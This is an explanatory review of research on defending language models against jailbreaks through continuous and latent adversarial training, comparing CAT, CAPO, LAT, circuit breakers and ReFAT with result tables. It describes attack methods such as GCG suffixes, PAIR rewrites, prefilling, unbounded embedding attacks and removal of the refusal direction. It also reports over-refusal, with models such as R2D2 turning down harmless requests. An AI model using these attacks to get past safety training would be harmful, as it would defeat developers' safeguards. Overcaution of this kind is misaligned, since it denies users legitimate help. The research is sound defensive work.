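# Continuous adversarial training of language models: how Sophie Xhonneux's 2024 paper was compared, re-tested and extended

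## What the 2024 paper did and claimed

Continuous adversarial training is a way of making language models harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Rewording a request or adding an odd-looking string of characters to the end can be enough. In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly looks for alterations that make the model fail, and the model learns to refuse despite them. In the continuous version, the algorithm alters the numbers that represent the words inside the model instead of the words themselves.

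Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) applied continuous adversarial training to chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They posted the paper on 24 May 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They concluded that a model that withstands numerical changes, which no user could type, also withstands attacks made of real text. They reported that their method used hundreds of times less computation than R2D2, the earlier method that trained against text attacks directly.

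### Attacks on text and attacks on numbers

A language model splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Everything the model computes afterwards starts from these embeddings, so an attacker can change either the text or the embeddings themselves.

A discrete attack changes the text. The paper uses three main ones:

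- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a suffix to the request and optimises it token by token.
- AutoDAN breeds jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR has one language model rewrite a request to another, again and again, in search of a version that works.

Searching over text is slow because the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length and tokens cannot be changed in small steps. A single GCG attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

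A continuous attack adds small amounts to the embeddings. The gradient gives the direction to change each number to make a harmful answer more likely. It can be applied directly to the embeddings, and a few steps are enough. The altered embeddings need not match any text, so only someone who runs the model on their own machine can use them as an attack. They can still be used for training, provided that the resistance the model gains carries over to text.

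Earlier researchers had trained older language models such as BERT against continuous attacks, mostly to improve their accuracy. At the same time as Xhonneux, Stephen Casper and colleagues perturbed a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation has one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

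Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the right answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part picks the alteration $\delta$, from a permitted set $T(x)$, that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still does well. Because the weights keep changing, the trainer has to solve the inner problem repeatedly, which takes most of the computation.

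The inner problem is slightly different for language models. A jailbreaker wants one particular harmful answer, $\hat{y}$, rather than any wrong answer, so the attack searches for the $\delta$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely.

### How CAT works

The first of the paper's two methods is continuous adversarial training (CAT). (The abstract in the NeurIPS listing of *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* still calls CAT by its older name, C-AdvUL, and the second method, CAPO, by its older name, C-AdvIPO.) Each adversarial example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always the same short apology. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with a classifier for detecting harmful answers.

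Training on one example starts with the attack. Every token embedding in the request may move, but only within a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its original position. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, at between 0.05 and 0.3 depending on the model. The attack then takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

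so that each number moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more likely.

Next comes the update of the weights, which minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\ \ \underbrace{+\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\ \ \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The "toward" term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility term trains the model on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ from a public chat dataset, with no attack. The first two terms have half the weight of the third, and each batch has seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

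CAT's loss has the same three terms as that of R2D2, an earlier method from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench. They had found that without the utility term a model can end up refusing everything. CAT trains against small moves in embedding space, whereas R2D2 trains against GCG suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues also added cut-offs to the toward and away terms, past which a term keeps only a thousandth of its slope. In early trials the away term tended to dominate, and when it did, the models stopped answering harmless requests.

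### CAPO, the version without chat data

The second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. It compares the model in training, $f_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

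The quantity $h$ measures, on a log scale, how much higher the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are in the trained model under attack than in the original model without an attack. The loss is smallest when $h$ reaches a fixed target. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2, or odds about 7.4 times those of the original model. Above the target the loss rises again, so training doesn't keep increasing $h$. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the square, which, taken literally, would push $h$ away from the target.) The frozen copy of the original model is always given the request without an attack, because attacking its input as well made training unstable.

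This is why, according to the paper, CAPO needs no chat data. The loss implicitly keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which should prevent it from refusing every request. But the CAPO loss uses only harmful requests, so it doesn't directly measure how the model responds to ordinary ones, and the results vary considerably between models.

### The cost comparison

The paper counts forward passes, which run an input through the model, and backward passes, which compute gradients. One R2D2 iteration has 224 ordinary and 32 harmful examples. Each harmful example gets five GCG steps, and each step takes 513 forward passes to try out candidate suffixes, so these steps take 82,080 forward passes per iteration. The losses need another 288 forward passes, and each iteration also takes 448 backward passes. Over 2,000 iterations, the total is 165,632,000 forward and backward passes.

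Each CAPO iteration has 64 harmful examples, each with ten attack steps and two loss terms, which requires 768 forward and 768 backward passes. Over 360 iterations, the total is 552,960 passes, about 299 times fewer than R2D2, and this is the paper's headline figure. CAT needs fewer passes than CAPO, with a total of 234,000, about 708 times fewer than R2D2. The CAT calculation assumes 54 ordinary examples per batch, but a batch of 64 with eight harmful examples has 56. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 699.

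The switch to continuous attacks accounts for only part of the reduction in computation. One attack update takes 2,570 passes in R2D2, while the whole ten-step continuous attack takes 20, a factor of 128.5. The rest comes from training on fewer attacked examples. By the same count, R2D2 processes 64,000, CAPO 23,040 and CAT 6,240. One weight update on a single A100 graphics processor took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO, though R2D2's batch is four times as large.

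### Results

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Llama 2. To save memory, they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. They compared these models with R2D2, a relative of Zephyr that Mazeika's group had released.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested on the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set, because running GCG on all of it took too much compute. Each request therefore changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and an attack that succeeds on none of the 40 could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

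The attack success rates in the table are the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. "Harmless answered" is the share of 40 innocent requests that the model did not refuse. MT-Bench grades open-ended chat answers out of ten.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 100 | 5.8 |
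| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 97.5 | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 65 | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 100 | 5.8 |
| | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | – | 64 | 5.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 7.3 |
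| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 72.5 | – |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.0 |

The central claim holds up well for GCG and AutoDAN. The training included neither attack, yet CAT prevented most of their successes on every model they had been able to break. PAIR still broke Mistral-7B 77.5% of the time after CAT, down from 90%, and CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3. This is the more worrying kind of failure because PAIR's rewritten requests read like ordinary language.

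CAPO did far better against PAIR, but it made the two 7B models refuse more harmless requests. Mistral with CAPO turned down more than a third of them. Xhonneux noted in the paper's code repository, *Continuous-AdvTrain*, that the Zephyr version "refused a lot of harmless requests" and promised a more sensible replacement. ContinuousAT, the group's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists six models, none of which is Zephyr with CAPO.

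The claim of "up to 100%" robustness rests on Phi-3 with CAPO, which withstood GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all 40 requests. The model was not fully robust to a fourth attack, reported in the appendix. This in-context attack fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance before the real request. CAPO reduced its success rate from 85% to 17.5%, or seven requests, while CAT reduced it to zero.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%, but the table and the bar chart give 60%. For Zephyr with CAT, the bar chart shows 0% under both GCG and PAIR, while the table shows 5% and 10%. The final table also labels that row CAPO, although an earlier version of the paper listed the same numbers under CAT. The AutoDAN and PAIR results for the original Llama 2 are swapped between the chart and the table. These inconsistencies don't change the overall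 picture, but a reader comparing later measurements with the paper should know which figure they are using.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the "simple adaptive attack" of Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, using the commands from its public repository. The attack succeeded every time against the original Phi-3. It never succeeded against Phi-3 trained with CAT or CAPO, or against Zephyr trained with CAT (on 39 requests, since one run did not finish). An attack designed specifically to defeat continuous adversarial training would be a harder test.

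### Where the robustness comes from

To test whether fine-tuning on refusals alone makes a model more robust, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with the same preference loss but without perturbing the embeddings. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 for Phi-3, a change of one request in each case. A different loss from research on machine unlearning did no better. The gain in robustness therefore comes from the perturbations, at least against GCG, the only attack in this comparison.

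The attacks used in training can also be simple. When each attack took one large step instead of ten small ones, CAPO cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. Scores on knowledge benchmarks fell slightly more with one step.

Within the ball, which limits how far an attack can move the embeddings, the trained models resisted embedding attacks better than the originals. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the attack broke every model. They took this as a sign that the gradients an attacker follows still worked, since some defences only look robust because they spoil those gradients. The result also means that CAT and CAPO do not protect an open model from anyone who has its weights, because that person can make unlimited changes to its embeddings.

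### The correlation between continuous and discrete robustness

Xhonneux and colleagues also argue from a correlation that robustness to continuous attacks indicates robustness to discrete ones. For versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, they compared the loss remaining after a continuous attack with the loss remaining after GCG, a discrete attack. A higher loss means the attack achieved less. They report a Pearson correlation of $r=0.99$ with $p=0.0075$ between the two losses.

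The text does not give the number of models, but the correlation and p-value together show that there were four. With four data points, the two-sided p-value in the standard test is exactly $1-|r|$, so a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives $p=0.0075$. Three points would put $p$ above 0.06, and five would put it at about 0.002 or lower. The paper's ablation also uses four ball sizes (0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1), and the correlation plot marks its points by ball size.

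So the correlation almost certainly comes from four versions of one small model. In the appendix's ball-size ablation, the model with the highest GCG loss, about 14.9, scores 0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. If that model is among the four, the most "robust" point belongs to a model that no longer works, and with so few points one outlier can produce most of a correlation. The attack results in the table are much better evidence for the paper's thesis than this figure.

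### Criticism of earlier evaluations

The paper also examines how researchers measure robustness, and this part does not depend on CAT being a good defence. Chat models use a chat template, which puts fixed markers around the user's message. Safety tests normally include the template, but common benchmarks of knowledge, such as MMLU, leave it out. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on these benchmarks. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that no real deployment switches the template on and off depending on what the user asks.

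R2D2 was their main example. It has the highest MMLU score of the Zephyr models in the table, including the original. They also tested it on Harmless, a set of 40 innocent requests they wrote as blunt commands in the style of HarmBench, and it answered only 42.5% of them when used with its template. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied with a polite version of the same request. It had evidently learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing as well as their harmful content.

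The paper's own models also refuse harmless questions to a degree. Of 5,700 MMLU questions asked with the template on, R2D2 refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. R2D2 and CAT are therefore much closer on this measure than on the Harmless scores. The other models with CAT each refused 20 or fewer, and the two with CAPO refused two and zero.

The same problem can hide harmful answers. PoliteHarmBench, the paper's second test set, rephrases the harmful requests politely and uses no attack. R2D2, which had resisted every GCG attack, gave harmful answers to 12.5% of these requests. Mistral with CAT gave them to 15% and Phi-3 with CAT to 10%, both well below the rates for the original models. Gemma's rate rose from 5% to 10% with CAPO, a difference of two requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful answers that the classifier had passed as safe,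 so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

Chat templates were still a problem in 2025, when the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* listed them among the settings that researchers had not standardised and often did not report clearly.

### Limits the authors stated

The first limitation Xhonneux and colleagues list is that the method depends on the quality and variety of the harmful requests in its training data. The method also has many settings that need careful tuning, and they expected better tuning alone to improve the balance between robustness and usefulness considerably. CAT's chat data may change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. They had no budget for models of 70 billion parameters or more, so the largest model in the study has 7 billion.

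They also warned that the method could make people overconfident about safety, and that a model's operator could use it to suppress any content, harmful or not. The robustness might not carry over to new kinds of attack, a question they left to future work. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues were among those who later took it up, in *MixAT*.

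## Rival methods of 2024: hidden layers, circuit breakers and refusal features

In 2024, several groups tried to defend language models by working on their internal representations. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's hidden layers, came first, in March. Xhonneux and colleagues call it concurrent with their own paper on continuous adversarial training (CAT), which they posted about two months later. Circuit breakers, which divert the model's processing when a harmful answer begins to form, followed in June, within weeks of CAT. A targeted version of LAT and a re-test that broke the circuit breakers both appeared in July. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which appeared in September, builds on CAT most directly. It also trains the model to refuse under a perturbation, but it finds that perturbation with a short calculation instead of a search.

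### Latent adversarial training

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden activations, and changes their values by adding to them. CAT perturbs these numbers before the first layer, when they are still the token's embedding, while LAT perturbs them at later layers.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argued in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a fault triggered only by rare inputs may be easier to reach by changing the activations directly, because higher layers represent text in a more abstract and compressed form. Training against such changes might then fix faults that nobody has found yet. Like CAT, the method applies perturbations only during training.

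Write $f_\theta$ for the layers below the perturbation and $g_\theta$ for those above it. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This version is untargeted. The perturbation makes the right answer $y_i$ less likely without steering the model towards any specific alternative, whereas CAT's attack aims at one particular harmful answer.

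Casper's group tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation, mostly against trojans (hidden triggers planted through poisoned training data) and unfamiliar attacks. For text generation, they perturbed layer 4 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B and compared this with perturbing the embeddings. LAT was better at making the model forget undesirable text on one dataset and about equal on the other. Against trojans, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other, and both methods entrenched the trojan further under some settings. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their results don't show which layer is better to perturb as a defence against them. They also left targeted attacks to future work.

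Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took up both, with Casper as one of the senior authors. Their attack perturbs four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30), each within its own limit, and only at the positions of the user's request. With $\hat{y}$ for the harmful answer and $y$ for the refusal, as before, the attack minimises

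$$-\log P(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The attack used by Sheshadri's group pushes the model towards the harmful answer and away from the refusal, whereas CAT's attack only pushes it towards the harmful answer. The model is then trained towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer, with an extra loss term that preserves its behaviour on ordinary chat. The two groups disagree about which loss to use to make harmful answers less likely. Sheshadri's group used $-\log(1-P(\hat{y}))$, the form in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried that form and could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

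Sheshadri and colleagues used Xhonneux-style embedding-space training as one of their baselines and also included it in their proposed method, adding LAT on top. Their experiment measures what hidden-layer perturbations add to embedding perturbations, but does not compare the two directly.

On Llama 2 7B, the embedding-space baseline by itself cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, fell from 27.7% to 4.3%. R2D2 was slightly better against GCG (0.7%) but worse against PAIR (6.5%) and prefilling (7.3%), and it took about 700 times as many forward and backward passes. These results from a separate group support CAT's central claim. They also left LAT little to improve, since no attack in the set worked more than 4.3% of the time against the baseline. Sheshadri's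 group report that adding LAT gave the best average robustness without requiring more passes. With LAT added, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, while the MT-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.622 to 0.586.

They also trained Llama 3 8B, but without an embedding-only version. After ordinary refusal training, the attack success rates were 14.3% for PAIR, 13.5% for prefilling and 3.9% for GCG. With both kinds of perturbation, they were 3.3%, 6.8% and 0.9%, and MMLU accuracy dropped from 63.9% to 61.3%. Without an embedding-only version to compare against, it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the hidden layers.

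Targeting a particular answer helped. An untargeted version, added to the same embedding-space training on Llama 3, did less damage to general performance than the targeted one. It was comparable or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

These rates depend heavily on the grader. The figures above come from StrongReject, an automatic grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. When Sheshadri and colleagues switched to the HarmBench classifier, PAIR's success rate against the embedding-space version of Llama 2 rose from 3.0% to 17.7%. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but the absolute numbers should not be compared with those in other papers.

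### Circuit breakers and their re-test

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, criticized both refusal training and adversarial training for teaching the model what to write in response to a harmful request while leaving in place the internal states that produce harmful text. Those states are still there if an attack gets past the refusal. Their method targets the states themselves and does not simulate attacks during training.

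It needs two sets of text: one that contains harmful answers, $x_s$, and one of ordinary conversations, $x_r$. Let $h_0$ be the activations of the frozen original model and $h$ those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the rerouting loss is 1. Training turns the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the old ones, when this loss reaches zero and stops changing them. The second loss keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Only the rerouting loss counts at first, but by the end of training the two losses have equal weight.

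Neither circuit-breaker loss specifies what the model should answer when its harmful processing is interrupted, so the model may produce a refusal or nonsense. In CAT, the "toward" term specifies the apology that the model should give. Zou's group added examples of refusals to the second set to keep Llama 3's ordinary refusals intact.

In the original tests, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss on capability benchmarks. The averages covered nine attacks and one condition with no attack. R2D2, the only adversarially trained model in the comparison, averaged 31.7%. Prefilling shows the difference in approach best, since it skips the point at which a model would normally refuse. It worked 46.9% of the time against R2D2 and 4.9% against Mistral with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers also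 increased refusals of ordinary user requests, from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

Zou's group ran an embedding attack with no limit on its size, the kind that broke every model in the CAT paper, and reported success rates of only 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3, which looked too low. In July, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test with a better version of the attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and succeeded 100% of the time on both models. Some of their changes alone had raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The full test also evaluated several answers per request, which gives the attacker more chances. They used the original evaluation script and classifier, and a check by hand suggested that the classifier was not overstating the result.

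Schwinn and Geisler noted that the same attack also succeeded every time against Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. It matters mainly for open-weight models, whose embeddings an attacker can edit. They recommended the attack as a sanity check, because a report of high robustness to unlimited embedding changes probably means that the test was too weak.

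Leo Schwinn is also a co-author of the CAT paper and so had an interest in a competing defence. That is a reason to read the comparison with care, though the code is public and the result is hard to dispute. The re-test overturns a claim made for circuit breakers that the CAT paper never made for its own method. It includes no new measurements of text-based attacks, where circuit breakers had their most practical results. Schwinn and Geisler mention only that other evaluators were finding successful handwritten jailbreaks.

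### The refusal direction

ReFAT builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024). Arditi's team stopped chat models from refusing requests by removing one direction from the models' activations. Adding the same direction made the models refuse even harmless requests.

Finding the direction takes only averages. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the last token of each request, and subtract the means:

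$$r=\text{mean}\big(h(x)\big)_{\text{harmful}}-\text{mean}\big(h(x)\big)_{\text{harmless}}$$

Let $\hat{r}$ be $r$ scaled to length 1. The removal used by Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, is

$$h'=h-(\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}+\bar{c}\,\hat{r}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average amount of $\hat{r}$ in harmless requests.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose harmless requests average $(1,2)$ and harmful ones $(4,6)$. The difference is $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r}=(0.6,0.8)$. A new harmful request with activations $(5,5)$ has a component along $\hat{r}$ of $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$, close to the harmful average of 7.2. Subtracting $7\hat{r}=(4.2,5.6)$ leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no refusal component. The harmless average along $\hat{r}$ is $0.6\times1+0.8\times2=2.2$,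 and adding $2.2\hat{r}$ gives $(2.12,1.16)$. The request now matches the harmless average along the refusal direction, and its perpendicular component, where the rest of its content would lie, is unchanged.

Yu and colleagues added the last term. On Llama 3, harmless requests are not centred on zero along this direction, and setting the component to zero degraded the model.

Yu's group then tested whether text attacks have the same effect. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks on 400 HarmBench requests and kept the cases that worked. For each attack, they compared the average activations before and after. In all three models tested, the shift aligned with the direction away from refusal much more closely than chance would explain, except in the earliest layers.

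A second experiment tested whether the jailbreaks depend on this shift in the refusal component. The researchers fed the successful jailbreaks to the models again but held the component at its average for the unattacked requests. The success rates of all four attacks collapsed, while the models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Resetting the component would have made little difference if the attacks had not altered it, so the shift appears to be part of how they work. This also suggests why training on numerical perturbations can prepare a model for text attacks, since both can change the same internal quantity.

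They also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They ranked the direction against 99 random vectors, and a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions usually has little to do with refusal. Comparing it with a gradient attack like CAT's would have been a much harder test.

### ReFAT and the comparison with CAT

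ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests, with the refusal direction removed half of the time. Like CAT, it also trains on ordinary conversations, but it has no term that makes harmful answers less likely. Because the refusal direction changes with the weights, Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. With batches of 32, this adds half a forward pass per training example. For speed, they left out the step that adds the harmless average back.

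They compared ReFAT with plain refusal training, R2D2, CAT and LAT on 400 requests, ten times as many as in the CAT paper. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automatic graders. "Direction removed" is an attack that deletes the refusal direction while the model runs. "Harmless answered" is the share of 100 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training example.

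| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Direction removed | Harmless answered | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 | – |
| | refusal only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1 / 1 |
| | R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566 / 6 |
| | CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11 / 11 |
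| | LAT | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11 / 11 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 | – |
| | refusal only | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 1 / 1 |
| | R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 80.0 | 2,566 / 6 |
| | CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 | 11 / 11 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 1.5 / 1 |

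This is a second independent confirmation of CAT, with one exception. Refusal training without perturbations barely reduced GCG's success rate, while CAT cut it by more than half on both models. But against PAIR on Mistral, CAT did no better than plain refusal training, which suggests that the perturbations contributed nothing to the improvement there. The CAT paper's own results were also weak in this case.

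ReFAT and CAT are about level against GCG on Llama 3. The gap between their attack success rates is about 1.6 percentage points, roughly the standard error of a rate near 12% measured on 400 requests. Among text attacks, ReFAT's advantage over CAT is clearest against PAIR, especially on Mistral, where its rate is less than half of CAT's. Its largest lead, though, is against the attack it trains on, which succeeds 10.4% of the time against ReFAT and 36.5% against CAT on Llama 3, and 21.1% and 67.2% on Mistral. Only someone who can alter the model's activations can carry out that attack, so these results are little evidence of how well either method resists users who can only type.

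Yu's group trained the other models on one shared dataset, but the LAT row uses a Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, which was trained on other data. That model's training probably included embedding-space attacks as well, as it did for the Llama 3 models with LAT in Sheshadri's study. LAT's lead against GCG and its deficit against PAIR could therefore come from the data as easily as from the method. Dékány and colleagues later tested LAT too, in their study of MixAT.

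Tuning also favoured ReFAT. Yu and colleagues tried four removal rates and four choices of layers for ReFAT, their own method, but kept CAT's published settings after finding that small changes to them often made performance much worse. Xhonneux and colleagues had not tuned those settings for Llama 3 or for Gemma 7B, the third model in the comparison.

ReFAT needs less computation than CAT or R2D2, but the savings are smaller than the paper claims. The paper reports that ReFAT uses 10 times fewer total passes than CAT and 1,700 times fewer than R2D2. Its table gives totals of 2.5 passes for ReFAT, 22 for CAT and 2,572 for R2D2, so the ratios are about 9 and 1,030. The figure of 1,700 matches the ratio for forward passes alone.

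Some GCG attacks still broke the Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT. In the paper's examples of these attacks, the model answered in Italian or in slang. The harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction resembled neither, and Yu's group suggested using more varied language to compute it.

Later research gives a broader reason to expect gaps. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has a different direction, and that removing one refusal component leaves others in place. According to the survey of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. ReFAT can only teach a model to refuse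 without its main refusal direction if other signs of harm remain for the model to use, and an attacker may be able to suppress those as well.

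## Re-tests with a wider set of attacks

A real attacker can try several methods on the same request and needs only one to work. The 2024 studies mostly reported a separate success rate for each attack, which does not measure this combined risk. Dékány and colleagues measured it in *MixAT*, posted in May 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year, by re-testing models trained with CAT, R2D2 and LAT. They were also introducing their own defence, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in CAT. But they published their code and models, and some of their extra checks make their own headline figures look less certain.

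### The at-least-one success rate

Their main measure is the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR), the share of requests that at least one attack in a set breaks. Let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 if it does not. For $n$ requests,

$$\text{ALO-ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{i,a}$$

Suppose there are ten requests and three attacks. The first attack breaks requests 1 and 2, the second breaks 3 and 4, and the third breaks 5 and 6. Each attack has a success rate of 20%, but the ALO-ASR is 60%. If all three attacks broke requests 1 and 2 instead, the ALO-ASR would be 20%.

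Adding attacks can raise an ALO-ASR but never lower it, so two ALO-ASRs are comparable only if they come from the same set of attacks. Each added attack also creates another chance for the automatic judge to misclassify a safe answer as harmful. If it misclassified 2% of safe answers, independently for each attack, seven attacks that always failed would still produce an ALO-ASR of about 13%.

### CAT against seven kinds of request

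Dékány's group used seven kinds of request. One was the harmful request unchanged, and three were GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, as in the 2024 paper. The fifth, PAP, rewords the request using persuasion techniques. The sixth, TAP, resembles PAIR, but its attacking model explores several rewrites at each step and drops the weak ones. The seventh was a collection of human-written jailbreak templates.

The table gives success rates in per cent on 40 HarmBench requests. The "released" models come from the inventors of the defence, and Dékány's group trained the "retrained" models with the public code. "XSTest answered" is the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model did not refuse.

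| Model | Training | Direct | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | ALO-ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| | CAT, released | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| | CAT, retrained | 0 | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| | R2D2, released | 7.5 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
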